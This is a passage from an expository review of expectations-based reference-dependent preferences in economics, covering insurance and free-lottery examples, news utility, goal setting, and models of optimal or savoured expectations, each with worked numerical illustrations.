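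U(uninsured | expected to be insured) = −50 + ½π − ½ × 3(100 − π) = 2π − 200

Insuring is a personal equilibrium if −π ≥ 2π − 200, that is, if the premium π is at most about $66.67. At premiums between $50 and $66.67, both plans are equilibria, and insuring is the preferred one because −π is greater than −100.

An agent that can commit only has to compare −π with −100. It insures at any premium up to $100.

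| Premium | Expects to insure: insure / don't | Expects not to insure: insure / don't | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −40 / −120 | −70 / −100 | Insures, −40 | Insures, −40 |
| $55 | −55 / −90 | −115 / −100 | Insures, −55 | Insures, −55 |
| $80 | −80 / −40 | −190 / −100 | Doesn't insure, −100 | Insures, −80 |

At a premium of $80, the agent would prefer to expect insurance and buy it. But once it expected to be insured, it would get −40 by not paying the premium and −80 by paying it, so it would not pay. Because it knows this, it cannot expect to be insured. It goes uninsured and gets −100, whereas committing to buy insurance would have given it −80. The agent would need a nonrefundable policy, because it would cancel one that offered a full refund at the last minute.

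Suppose the agent expects to lose nothing and hears about both the risk and the insurance only at the last minute. Paying a premium of π is then worth −4π and taking the risk is worth −200, so the agent pays no more than $50, the average loss. The same agent will therefore pay up to $50, $66.67 or $100 for the same insurance, depending on when it hears of the choice and when it has to decide.

Kőszegi and Rabin find the same order in a more elaborate example with diminishing sensitivity, in which a person has an even chance of ending up with $999,900 or $1,000,100. To avoid the risk, this person would pay about $9 if they had expected exactly $1 million and the gamble came as a surprise, $48 if they had anticipated the decision, and $71 if they could commit in advance. When the two amounts are $500,000 and $1.5 million, commitment makes no difference to what they would pay, because at these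 stakes the ordinary value of money matters far more than gains and losses relative to expectations.

### Refusing a free chance

At a premium of $100, the insurance costs as much as the agent could possibly lose. If the loss were 90 percent likely instead of 50 percent, going uninsured would be worth −108, so an agent that could commit would rather give up $100 for certain than have a 10 percent chance of keeping it.

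The same thing happens with gains. Suppose an agent can accept, at no cost, a probability p of winning g dollars. If it commits to accepting, its utility is

pg + ηp(1 − p)g − ηλp(1 − p)g = pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)]

The first term is the average winnings. The others are the agent's pleasure at winning when it might have lost and its pain at losing when it might have won. The total is negative when (1 − p)η(λ − 1) is greater than 1. So if η(λ − 1) exceeds 1, the agent will refuse the gamble when the chance of winning is small enough. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this realistic, because the condition holds whenever losses weigh at least twice as much as gains overall.

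With η = 1 and λ = 3, a 10 percent chance of $100 brings $10 in average winnings, $9 in elation and −$27 in disappointment, so it is worth −$8. This agent refuses any chance below one half. A 25 percent chance is worth even less, −$12.50, which is the lowest value of all, because the higher chance raises the agent's hopes faster than it raises the average winnings.

Kőszegi and Rabin compare this to an example from the psychologists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, in which a small chance of release makes a prisoner worse off because it makes staying in prison much harder to bear.

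The agent that refuses the ticket has lowered its expectations, but all its beliefs are accurate. With the ticket, it would have expected a 10 percent chance of winning, and now it expects to win nothing. It would do even better to keep the ticket and expect nothing, which would be worth 20, with 10 from average winnings and 10 from pleasant surprise. But that expectation would be false, and an agent with accurate beliefs can stop hoping for the prize only by giving up the chance of winning it.

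The agent also has to give up the chance early. If it expects nothing and is offered the ticket just before the draw, it will value the ticket at 20 and take it. But if it saw the offer coming, it will also have known that it would accept, so it will have spent the month hoping and will end up with −8. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that an agent that cannot commit never plans to choose a first-order stochastically dominated option, because for any fixed expectation it prefers the better lottery. An agent can want the worse lottery only if its choice changes its expectation.

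An agent who avoids hope but judges its chances accurately can look just like a pessimist to an observer. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that when η = 1 and λ is between 1 and 2, a CPE agent makes the same choices as someone who has no feelings of gain or loss but gives too little weight to good outcomes. When λ is 2, the agent treats a probability p of winning as if it were p², so it values a 10 percent chance like a 1 percent chance. Choices alone can't reveal whether such an agent dislikes being disappointed or underrates its chances. Above λ = 2, ordinary pessimism can't explain the agent's choices, because it never makes a chance of winning worth less than nothing. At λ = 3, the 10 percent chance would need a weight of minus 8 percent.

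### Whether refusing is irrational

The obvious objection is that, however the draw turns out, a person who takes a free ticket has at least as much money as one who refuses it. Most theories of rational choice, including Gul's, rule out preferring an option that is dominated in this way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues include respect for dominance among the assumptions behind Gul's theory. Under its formula, a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth 10/(1 + 0.9β), which shrinks as disappointment matters more but never reaches zero. So an agent can care a great deal about disappointment and still accept every free chance.

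A defender of CPE could limit the strength of loss aversion. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that with η = 1, a CPE agent respects dominance if λ is at most 2. But many applications assume a λ of 2 or higher. Masatlioglu and Raymond add that the studies that estimated λ did not use the CPE formula, so it is unclear how those estimates apply to CPE.

The better defence is that disappointment is a real harm, which the objection leaves out by counting only money. Losing a raffle after a month of hoping feels different from never having entered. If the hope will hurt more than the chance of winning is worth, giving up the chance is no stranger than paying for an anaesthetic. Loomes and Sugden argued that, under their theory, choices that violate expected utility can be defended as rational and dynamically consistent. Bell intended the model in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*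 as advice on how people should decide, as well as a description of how they do.

This defence is sound in principle, but it depends on the disappointment being as large as the formula implies. There is good reason to doubt this for small gambles, because people face many risks at once. Suppose the agent with η = 1 and λ = 3 also faces an unavoidable, unrelated coin toss that will win or lose it $1,000. If it considers both risks together, the 10 percent chance of $100 is worth +$1 instead of −$8, and it accepts. The two draws it compares differ on the large toss half the time, and in those cases the ticket adds nothing on average to the distance between them. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that if people took all their risks into account, reference points would have almost no effect on their attitude to small ones. They suspect that people often look at gambles one at a time and so worry about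 losses that other gains will cancel out. For this and other reasons, they think a person's true welfare is probably closer to consumption utility than their formula implies. By that measure, refusing the ticket gives up $10 on average.

The prisoner is a better case for refusing, since nothing else in a prisoner's life is likely to offset the loss of a hoped-for release. But release is also worth a great deal in itself. Kőszegi and Rabin note that with diminishing sensitivity, the pain of missing a gain grows more slowly as the gain gets larger, while the gain's consumption value grows in proportion. The argument for giving up hope is therefore weaker when the hoped-for gain is large.

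Kőszegi and Rabin also describe refusing free chances as an extreme form of the strong risk aversion people show when they buy expensive insurance. Masatlioglu and Raymond disagree that this refusal is just extreme risk aversion. They prove that unless consumption utility is linear, a CPE agent that violates dominance will also sometimes prefer the riskier of two lotteries with the same average, which a risk-averse agent would never do. They do not dispute that disappointment might be worth avoiding.

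### The same preferences, earlier or later

Kőszegi and Rabin say that personal equilibrium and CPE are one theory of what people want, applied to people who decide at different times, even though personal equilibrium forbids choosing a dominated option and CPE sometimes requires it. The insurance example supports them. Going uninsured and expecting to is worth −100 whether or not the agent can commit. But switching to insurance at $80 is worth −190 if the agent still expects to be uninsured when it pays, and −80 if its expectations have had time to adjust.

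Someone who saw only the choices might still conclude that the preferences were different. Masatlioglu and Raymond point out that choices under CPE are always transitive, meaning that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. An agent that follows its preferred personal equilibrium can make intransitive choices.

Applying the theory requires knowing how long an expectation takes to settle. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that insurance on a rented car or a pair of skis is a late decision and that most other insurance is an early one. They call it a weakness that the theory doesn't specify the delay, but argue that the right concept will often be intuitively clear and that, when it isn't, people's choices can reveal it.

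The second suggestion is less helpful than it sounds, because researchers must also infer people's loss aversion from the same choices. Suppose a customer pays $80 to insure against a 50% chance of losing $100, and η is 1. If the customer decided early, λ must be at least 2.2. If they decided late, it must be at least 7. A researcher who sees the purchase but doesn't know how quickly expectations adjust cannot tell moderate loss aversion from extreme loss aversion. Refusing a free chance of winning something would distinguish the two cases, since someone who decides late and knows their options never plans to refuse one, but few people are offered one outside a laboratory.

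When the uncertainty ends also matters. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a choice between $10,000 in a month and a coin toss for $25,000 in a month, where the coin lands immediately. The agent has a month to get used to the result, so only the average matters and the toss is worth $12,500. But if the coin lands at the end of the month, an agent with η = 1 and λ = 3 spends the month expecting a 50% chance of $25,000, and the toss is worth nothing to it. This agent would be much better off finding out at once, provided that it feels no gain or loss when the coin lands.

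## Expectations over several periods: news, surprises and goals

An agent has bet on a coin toss for $25,000, to be paid in a month. If it feels nothing when it learns the result, it is best off learning the result at once. But people usually feel something when they hear good or bad news, even if the money comes later. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin therefore treat every change in an agent's beliefs about its present or future consumption as a gain or loss in itself. This kind of gain–loss utility is called news utility.

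### How much news about the future counts

In each period t, the agent's utility is

u_t = m(c_t) + Σ γ_{t,τ} N(F_{t,τ}|F_{t−1,τ})

The sum runs over the current period and every later period τ. F_{t,τ} is what the agent believes at the end of period t about consumption in period τ, and F_{t−1,τ} is what it believed one period earlier. N converts the change in beliefs into gain–loss utility, using η and λ as before. The weight γ (gamma) is 1 for news about the current period. For news about later periods, it lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with distance. The examples below have only one later period, so γ there is the weight on news about that period.

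If γ is 0, the agent feels nothing until it consumes, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's earlier papers. If γ is 1, hearing about a loss in advance hurts as much as hearing about it at the time. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a value between 0 and 1 most plausible, but in 2009 they knew of very little evidence on the question.

The function N compares the worst outcomes under the new beliefs with the worst under the old ones, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. Suppose an employee who thought bonuses of $0 and $10,000 were equally likely now thinks $2,000 and $12,000 are equally likely. The employee feels a gain of $2,000. If the new possibilities are instead $2,000 and $8,000, the employee feels a gain on the worse outcome and a loss on the better one. The original rule, which compares every outcome with every other, would make an agent with an uncertain future feel a loss in every period,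 even if it learned nothing.

With η = 1 and λ = 3, the coin toss for $25,000 is now worth 12,500(1 − γ) dollars if the coin lands a period before the money arrives. It beats a certain $10,000 only if γ is below 0.2.

### When an early hint is worth having

Suppose the employee is equally likely to get no bonus or $10,000 in December and can't affect which. In March, a colleague offers a hint that is right with probability q, where q is more than one half. In units of the bonus, the employee's expected gain–loss utility after taking the hint is

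−½γη(λ − 1)(q − ½) − q(1 − q)η(λ − 1)

The first term comes from the hint in March. A good hint raises the chance of a bonus from ½ to q and a bad one lowers it by the same amount, but the bad hint hurts more than the good one pleases. The second term comes from December, when the employee finds out whether the hint was right.

Without the hint, all the gain–loss utility comes in December and averages −¼η(λ − 1). The hint therefore saves (q − ½)²η(λ − 1) in December and costs ½γ(q − ½)η(λ − 1) in March. It is welcome only if

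γ < 2(q − ½)

At q = 0.75, γ has to be below 0.5. With η = 1 and λ = 3, and money in thousands of dollars, expected gain–loss utility is:

| γ | No hint | Hint that is right 75 percent of the time | Full answer in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5 | −4.375 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −5 | −6.25 | −5 |

The last row shows why an agent might avoid partial news even if it is indifferent to the timing of news. A hint can raise the employee's hopes in March, but if the news in December is bad, the extra pain then is greater than the pleasure in March. A full answer in March avoids this problem, and it is better than waiting whenever γ is below 1.

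The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid piecemeal news and an incentive to get full news early. Kőszegi and Rabin prove versions of both for any number of signals about an outcome with two possible values. Combining two pieces of news always helps if it delays neither of them, and no other arrangement is better than learning everything at once.

Weak hints are the least welcome. A hint lowers expected utility in March in proportion to q − ½, but raises it in December in proportion to (q − ½)². An employee would want a hint that is right 51 percent of the time only if γ were below 0.02.

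Someone who has just had bigger news is an exception. If the employee hears in the morning that the company has lost its main client, a minor rumour in the afternoon can make the day's loss larger or smaller but can't turn it into a gain. Good and bad rumours then count equally, so listening doesn't hurt on average and leaves less to find out in December.

None of this requires the employee to believe anything false, and news still can't lower their expectations on average.

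The evidence that Kőszegi and Rabin cite for a dislike of piecemeal news is indirect, because it comes from experiments in which people chose how much to bet rather than how to receive news. In a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, people bet much less on a repeated lottery when they saw the result of every round than when they saw only the combined result of three. Later experimenters found that this difference was mostly due to how often people got feedback rather than how often they could change their bets, and that it was larger among professional traders than among students. In 2009 Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no study that had directly tested whether people dislike getting news in pieces.

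Many investors check their portfolios every day, which is also a difficulty for the model. If news came in ever smaller pieces and the agent felt each one fully, its utility would fall without limit. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this unrealistic, because a reference point would not fully adjust between tiny pieces of news. They add that people may be curious, or may enjoy following a game as it happens.

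News utility also weakens the objection that an agent facing a large unavoidable risk should not refuse a free 10 percent chance of $100. The objection assumes that the agent learns both results together. If it hears the raffle result separately, before it can spend any of the money, the ticket is worth 10 − 18γ, which is negative when γ is above about 0.56. So worrying about a small risk in isolation isn't necessarily a mistake. However, the model can't explain some experiments that Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge, in which people treated two gambles separately even though they knew they would hear both results at the same time.

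### The surprise an agent cannot give itself

An agent with some control over the outcome can try to create good news. Suppose a saver has $100 to divide between this year and next, earns no interest, and gets less from each extra dollar in a year than from the one before. The best plan is to spend $50 each year. But once the saver expects to do this, an extra dollar of spending now is a pleasant surprise, with weight η. The news that there will be a dollar less next year is a loss with weight γηλ. The first extra dollar changes total utility by

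η(1 − γλ)m′(50)

where m′(50) is the value of one more dollar to someone who is spending $50. If γ is below 1/λ, this is positive and the saver will break the plan.

Kőszegi and Rabin work backward to find which plans are credible. In the last year, the saver spends whatever is left. Knowing this, the saver finds the first-year amounts that are personal equilibria and picks the best one. They solve longer problems by repeating these steps, and in each period the agent can count only on later plans that it will carry out. The result is a preferred personal equilibrium for many periods.

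When γ is below 1/λ, the best credible plan satisfies

(1 + η)m′(c₁) = (1 + γηλ)m′(c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are spending in the two years. Let m be the natural logarithm, with η = 1 and λ = 3. If γ is 0.2, the saver spends about $56 this year and $44 next year. If γ is 0, the amounts are about $67 and $33, which is as bad for the saver as losing 6 percent of the money and dividing the rest evenly.

The saver foresaw the extra spending, so it brings no pleasant surprise when it happens. They would be better off if they could lock away half the money in advance.

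If γ is at least 1/λ, the thought of having less next year hurts enough to keep the saver to the even split. But this depends on having a definite plan. Suppose γ is 0.5, the amount of money could vary widely, and the saver learns it only at the start of the first year. If the amount is the median, the saver spends 60 percent of it that year, whereas a saver who had always known the amount would have spent half. The uncertain saver had already considered spending less next year, so a cut feels partly like a smaller gain rather than a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people may make rigid plans for this reason, even when flexibility would be useful.

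### A lifetime of news

Pagel's *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Life-Cycle Consumption* (2017) applied news utility to a person who earns an uncertain income, saves and eventually retires. The model produces three patterns economists have reported in household spending.

The first is a slow response to changes in income. After a lasting fall in income, a person has to spend less, but cutting spending at once means falling short of what they expected this year. By next year their expectations will have come down, and the same cut will hurt less. They therefore put off part of the cut, managing their expectations by waiting for them to fall. With η = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 0.75, spending at first changes by only about 71 percent of a lasting change in income, compared with 100 percent in the standard model.

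The second pattern is that spending rises early in life and falls later. Uncertainty about future income makes people expect losses, which hurt less when they have more to spend, so young people with decades of uncertainty ahead save more. As the uncertainty resolves, this motive to save weakens and the temptation to overspend outweighs it.

The third is a drop in spending at retirement. In the model, income becomes certain at that point, so extra spending now means a definite loss later. With the same parameters, a person gives future spending only 83 to 88 percent of its proper weight in their last working period, but full weight after retirement, because γ is above 1/λ.

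Pagel concludes that the slow response makes people better off but the other two patterns make them worse off. The slow response seems to be the best support for the model, because the usual alternative explanation, that people cannot borrow, does not fit the evidence well. The rise and fall of spending is weaker support, since many other theories predict it. Economists also dispute whether consumption drops at retirement. One well-known study found no drop after accounting for things like work expenses and home-cooked meals.

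### Why an agent may want to expect a lot

For a fixed outcome, a high expectation only makes an agent less happy, but it can be useful if it changes what the agent does. The saver with a high enough γ keeps to the even split because departing from it would feel like a loss. Several economists have proposed that people use goals in the same way to overcome impatience.

In *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, Suvorov and van de Ven (2008) consider an agent with a task that will take effort c tomorrow and bring a larger reward v the day after. The agent is biased towards the present and multiplies the value of anything in the future by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. Today β applies equally to the effort and the reward, so the agent wants to do the task. Tomorrow the effort will be immediate but the reward will still count for only βv, so without gain–loss utility the agent would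 do the task only if βv were at least c.

The agent's goal is what it expects today to do tomorrow. It can't revise the goal later, it can set only goals that it will carry out, and it feels gains and losses in effort and in reward separately. If it expects to work, working is worth −c + βv and not working is worth ηc − βηλv, because it saves some effort but loses a reward it was counting on. It will keep to this goal if

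β ≥ (c/v)(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ)

If it expects not to work, not working is worth 0 and working is worth −c(1 + ηλ) + βv(1 + η). It will stay idle if

β ≤ (c/v)(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

With c = 4, v = 10, η = 1 and λ = 3, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8:

| β | Expects to work: work / don't | Expects not to work: work / don't | Goals the agent will carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 / 1 | −14 / 0 | Don't work |
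| 0.3 | −1 / −5 | −10 / 0 | Work; don't work |
| 0.6 | 2 / −14 | −4 / 0 | Work; don't work |
| 0.9 | 5 / −23 | 2 / 0 | Work |

Without gain–loss utility, the agent would work only if β were at least 0.4. So at β = 0.3, a high expectation leads the agent to do a task it would otherwise put off. The high expectation does not make the agent worse off, because the agent does the work, gets the reward and suffers no disappointment.

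In the row for β = 0.6, the agent is patient enough to do the task without a goal, but if it expects not to work, it won't, because the effort would be an unexpected loss that the unexpected reward wouldn't make up for. Stronger loss aversion makes goals effective for more impatient agents, but it can also make low expectations self-fulfilling for more patient ones.

As with the shoe shopper, there is a tipping point between the two expectations. At β = 0.6, the agent works if it expected to do so with a chance of more than 20 percent. At β = 0.3, the chance must be above 71 percent. Suvorov and van de Ven mostly assume that the agent sets the best goal it will carry out. This assumption is more plausible for someone starting a new task than for someone who has often failed at it and has good reason to expect another failure.

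Goals can also be too rigid when the task might turn out to be hard. Suppose the reward is 10 and the effort is equally likely to be 4 or 14, and the agent learns which before starting. The sensible plan is to work only when the effort is 4, which yields 3 on average. But this plan leaves the agent unsure whether it will work and get the reward. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the resulting gains and losses lower its utility by 3.5 on average, more than the 3 the plan yields. If β is 0.5, the best goal the agent can keep is never to work, even though the easy version of the task is worth doing whether the agent judges it today or tomorrow.

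### Painful goals and goals that don't stick

In *Self-Regulation through Goal Setting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2008), a goal need not match what the agent expects. The agent can aim for any possible result, and the actual result depends on both effort and luck. Higher goals are more motivating because a lazy agent is more likely to miss them. But at any given level of effort, a higher goal makes the agent less happy, just as a higher reference point does in Kőszegi and Rabin's first proposition. The agent therefore sets the lowest goal that will get it to work. A more impatient agent needs a higher goal, and beyond some point the required goal would cause so much disappointment that the agent prefers to set none and do little.

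Hsiaw (2014), in *Goal-Setting and Self-Control*, gets a similar benefit from goals without loss aversion. The agent owns a project whose value changes at random, and it must decide when to pay a cost I and collect that value. An impatient agent collects too soon. If the agent had expected a large profit, part of the profit no longer counts as a gain. This works like an extra fee for collecting, which gives the agent a reason to wait. When expectations are accurate, the agent collects once the project is worth

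gI/(g − 1 − η)

Here g depends on how the project's value behaves and is higher for more impatient agents, and η must be less than g − 1. Suppose g is 3 for an impatient agent and 2 for a patient one. The best time for both to collect is when the project is worth twice the cost. Without gain–loss utility, the patient agent collects then, but the impatient agent collects when the project is worth only 1.5 times the cost. With an η of 0.5, the impatient agent also waits until the project is worth twice the cost. With an η of 1, it waits too long, until the project is worth three times the cost. A patient agent never benefits from gain–loss utility in this model, because it already waits the right amount of time without it.

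All of this depends on the agent being stuck with an earlier expectation. Hsiaw shows that if the agent can choose a new goal when it collects, it will choose the lowest one, as though it had expected the project to be worth nothing. It then gets the full pleasure of beating its goal and has no reason to wait for more. Suppose instead that it doesn't know in advance whether the old expectation or the new goal will count. Gain–loss utility then makes the agent with g = 3 more patient only if the old expectation counts more than two thirds of the time. If it counts less often than that, gain–loss utility makes the agent collect sooner than it would without any goal.

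Some evidence suggests that earlier goals keep some of their force even when people can revise them. In *Self-set Goals are Effective Self-Regulation Tools Despite Goal Revision*, Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger had people set goals for an online task either a few days ahead or right at the start. People who set goals ahead of time set higher ones, as one would expect if people are more ambitious about work that isn't immediate. They also worked more, although they could easily have revised their goals. This doesn't establish that earlier goals work by making a poor result feel like a loss.

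## The view that agents choose their beliefs

If expectations caused only disappointment and elation, an employee with an even chance of no bonus or a $10,000 bonus would be best off expecting nothing. Gollier and Muermann raise this problem for Bell's theory. Most people don't expect the worst, so either they cannot choose their beliefs or expectations also affect them in some other way.

Kőszegi and Rabin require beliefs to be accurate, so agents cannot choose them. The usual defence is that accurate beliefs lead to the best decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, reply that this makes accurate beliefs best only for someone whose expectations do not affect how they feel now. This is a serious problem for any theory in which expectations affect utility, because the belief that leads to the best decisions may not give the agent the best life, and it is unclear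 why the agent should end up with it.

Requiring accurate beliefs also limits a modeller's freedom. Brunnermeier and Parker try to limit it in another way, by requiring the modeller to state what beliefs are good for and then work out which beliefs serve that purpose best.

### Optimism and what it costs

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people enjoy looking forward to good things. At every moment, their happiness depends on what they expect to consume later. The best beliefs, which Brunnermeier and Parker call optimal expectations, are those that maximize average happiness over a lifetime of T periods:

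W = E[(1/T) Σ Êₜ U(c₁*, …, c_T*)]

Here Êₜ is the agent's own expectation in period t, and c* is what the agent consumes when it acts on its beliefs. The outer E uses the true probabilities, because those determine what actually happens to the agent. The agent gets its beliefs once, at the start, and then updates them correctly as it learns more. It can misjudge how likely an event is, but it cannot believe that an impossible event might happen, so someone without a lottery ticket cannot expect to win the lottery.

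With one decision now and one outcome later, the objective becomes

W = ½ Σ π̂ₛ u(cₛ*) + ½ Σ πₛ u(cₛ*)

where π̂ₛ is the probability the agent believes in and πₛ is the true one. (This leaves out a constant discount factor.) The first half is the pleasure of anticipation and the second is the actual result. If the employee waiting for a bonus has nothing to decide, beliefs cannot affect the second half, and the best belief is that the $10,000 is certain. Only the risk of bad decisions holds optimism back.

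A bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth can stake any share of that wealth, at even odds, on an event with a true probability of 60 percent. If the bettor believes the probability is p, where p is at least one half, they will stake a share 2p − 1, so a bettor with accurate beliefs stakes 20 percent.

If the bettor's belief rises from 60 to 61 percent, anticipation becomes more pleasant by about 0.0043 units of utility, while the actual result gets worse by only 0.0002. At 62 percent, the gain roughly doubles to 0.0089 and the loss quadruples to 0.0008. A little optimism does very little harm because it moves the stake only slightly away from the best one. Brunnermeier and Parker show that this holds quite generally.

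The best belief is the one at which a further step of optimism would cost as much as it brings. With π for the true probability, it satisfies

p − π = p(1 − p) ln[p/(1 − p)]

For π = 0.6, the solution is about 0.82, and the bettor stakes 65 percent of their wealth. While they wait, the bet seems as good to them as a sure gain of 26 percent. At the true odds, it is worse than not betting and equivalent to a sure loss of 11 percent. Averaged over the two periods, the optimist's well-being is equivalent to a sure gain of almost 6 percent, compared with 2 percent for the accurate bettor. This average gives the pleasant wait half the weight, and the case for optimism is weaker if the wait should count for less. The weights matter a great deal, and Brunnermeier and Parker used a weighted average in an earlier version of the paper.

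People with the same tastes and information can also have different optimal beliefs. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75 percent chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 percent of investors believe the chance is 82 percent and buy the asset, while the other 22 percent believe it is 38 percent and bet against it. Both groups overestimate the chance that their own bet will succeed.

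When mistakes do more harm, optimal beliefs become more realistic. Someone with a very uncertain income who can buy fair insurance is better off with beliefs that lead them to buy it. They then start life less happy than someone who has no insurance available and can stay optimistic. In the same model of saving, people who do not insure repeatedly earn less than they expected. They do not learn from this because they blame bad luck each time.

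Brunnermeier and Parker's model explains why people don't all expect the worst, but it does so by leaving out disappointment, which is the reason to expect the worst. In the model, an employee who was sure of getting $10,000 and gets nothing is poorer than they expected to be, but doesn't also feel disappointed.

### Savouring against disappointment

Gollier and Muermann's model includes both the pleasure of looking forward and the pain of disappointment. The agent picks an anticipated payoff y to maximize

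k·u(y, y) + Σ qₛ u(cₛ, y)

The payoffs cₛ have true probabilities qₛ. Utility u(c, y) rises with the payoff c and falls with the anticipated payoff y. The first term is the pleasure of savouring y in advance, and its weight k is larger for people who care more about anticipation or have longer to wait. The second term is the average utility the agent will get when the outcome arrives.

The anticipated payoff y is the lottery's certainty equivalent under the agent's chosen probabilities, so it must lie between the worst and best possible payoffs. If k is zero, the optimal y is the worst possible payoff, which is the problem with Bell's theory. As k grows without limit, the optimal y rises to the best possible payoff.

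To find the best y in between, take the employee with an even chance of $10,000 and measure money in units of $10,000. Suppose each dollar of anticipation takes away as much as a loss of 50 cents, so that x = c − y/2, and let utility be x − x²/2. Gollier and Muermann solve this quadratic case in general. Here, setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

y* = (2k − 1)/(k + 1)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. To anticipate y, the employee has to believe that the chance of a bonus is 2y/(1 + y).

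| Weight on savouring (k) | Anticipated bonus | Believed chance of the bonus | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | $3,333 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | $5,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 or more | $10,000 | 100% | 50% |

The employee's belief is accurate only when k happens to be 0.8. Below that the employee is a pessimist, and above it an optimist.

The moderate beliefs in the middle of the table depend on the curved utility function. With the straight-line gain–loss function and the same even chance, each extra dollar of anticipation adds k in savouring and lowers average gain–loss utility by η(1 + λ)/2, which is 1.5 when η = 1 and λ = 2. The employee therefore does best to expect nothing if k is below 1.5 and to be certain of the bonus if k is above 1.5. So with savouring, not everyone expects the worst, but those who don't may be certain of the best outcome instead of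 holding moderate beliefs.

An agent that chooses its anticipation also has no reason to refuse a free chance of winning. Under choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE), an agent may refuse a free raffle ticket because it cannot accept the ticket without hoping to win. Gollier and Muermann's agent can accept the ticket and still expect nothing. Gollier and Muermann prove that this agent never prefers a stochastically dominated lottery, because the better lottery gives more utility at any fixed anticipation y, and choosing y again for that lottery cannot lower the agent's utility.

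This proof assumes that the agent can choose from the same range of anticipations whichever lottery it takes. If the range depends on the lottery, the agent may prefer a worse lottery. For example, an agent with k = 0 and a certain $5,000 cannot expect less than $5,000. It might welcome a one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing, because it could then expect nothing and be delighted by the $5,000. Jouini, Karehnke and Napp (2014), in *On Portfolio Choice with Savoring and Disappointment*, revise the model so that the range is no longer fixed from outside, which lets them compare lotteries with different possible payoffs consistently.

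The two theories differ on how optimism affects risk-taking. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists take more risk. In Gollier and Muermann's model of investment, under standard assumptions about risk aversion, people who savour more take less risk, because anticipating a lot makes them more vulnerable to a bad result. Gollier and Muermann cite a survey by Selima Ben Mansour and colleagues in which more optimistic people were also more risk-averse. They add that many households own no shares, which is hard to explain if everyone is too optimistic about their investments. This is some reason to prefer their model, though a correlation in one survey is weak evidence.

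The theories also differ on the value of early news. An employee with k = 1 in the table would have an average utility of 0.375 if they learned early whether the bonus was coming, and 0.3125 if they did not, because early news would let them savour a bonus that was coming and avoid hoping for one that was not. Gollier and Muermann find that their agents prefer early news in general. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents can be better off without it, since ignorance leaves more room for optimism.

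### When the outcome gets closer

A shorter wait leaves less time for savouring, so k is smaller. In the table, when k falls from 1 to 0.8, the employee's believed chance of a bonus falls from 67 to 50 percent. Gollier and Muermann conclude that people will lower their expectations as the outcome approaches, which fits psychological studies of bracing for bad news.

In their model, however, the agent chooses a belief only once. *Dynamic beliefs* (Macera, 2014) follows the chosen belief over time. The agent enjoys anticipation and also reacts to changes in it. If the prize is valuable enough, the agent becomes less optimistic as the payoff date approaches, because possible disappointment in the last period matters more and more relative to the remaining pleasure of looking forward. Macera applies this to productivity bonuses and finds that declining optimism makes workers cheaper to motivate,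 and that the best bonuses are large and infrequent.

If people react to changes in what they expect, they may also find it painful to lower their expectations. Matthey (2008), in *Yesterday's expectation of tomorrow determines what you do today*, calls this part of utility adjustment utility. It is close to Kőszegi and Rabin's news utility. In her model, the total utility of an action is

Σ [uᵃ(p) + vᵃ(p|pʳ)] + uᵒ(x) + vᵒ(x|r)

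The sum covers the periods before the outcome. In each period, the agent gets uᵃ from looking forward to the prospect p, and vᵃ from comparing p with a reference expectation pʳ. This reference expectation depends on the agent's past expectations, with recent ones counting most. The last two terms are the value of the outcome x in itself and in comparison with its own reference point r.

Matthey asked 47 students about someone who hears on Friday that they will get a raise and learns on Monday that it was a mistake. Of these, 44 thought the person would be happier on Monday if nobody had mentioned a raise. Irritation at the mistake might explain some of this, but not the results of her second survey. She asked 78 other students about someone who learns that their colleagues will earn €50,000. Of these, 61 thought the person would be happier if they had expected the colleagues to earn €60,000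 than if they had expected €40,000. Both surveys were only about imaginary people.

Matthey assumes rational expectations in her analysis of equilibrium, so her agents cannot choose their beliefs. But if they could, adjustment utility would discourage them from lowering their expectations. Suppose an employee expects a $5,000 bonus and will get it. With γ as the weight on news about the future, lowering the expectation to zero reduces utility by 5γηλ now and adds 5η later, when the bonus comes as a pleasant surprise. This is worthwhile only if γ is below 1/λ, or 0.5 when λ is 2. If the bonus is not going to come, the same change reduces utility by 5γηλ now and avoids a loss of 5ηλ later, which is worthwhile whenever γ is below 1. Lowering one's expectations therefore works better for softening real bad news than for creating good news. But someone who has always expected the worst never incurs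 the initial loss, so adjustment utility does not completely solve the problem with Bell's theory.

### Managed Expectations Theory

*Managed Expectations Theory* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 2025) makes the most direct recent claim that people choose low expectations. Its reference point hypothesis is that the probability someone gave an outcome in advance affects how they feel about it afterwards, so pessimists feel better whether the outcome is good or bad. Its created likelihoods hypothesis is that people know this and deliberately make their estimates more pessimistic than an outside observer's would be.

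Four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults support the reference point hypothesis. Good outcomes brought more utility when they had seemed less likely, and bad outcomes brought more utility when they had seemed more likely. Kőszegi and Rabin would also predict this result, which does not require anyone to hold an inaccurate belief.

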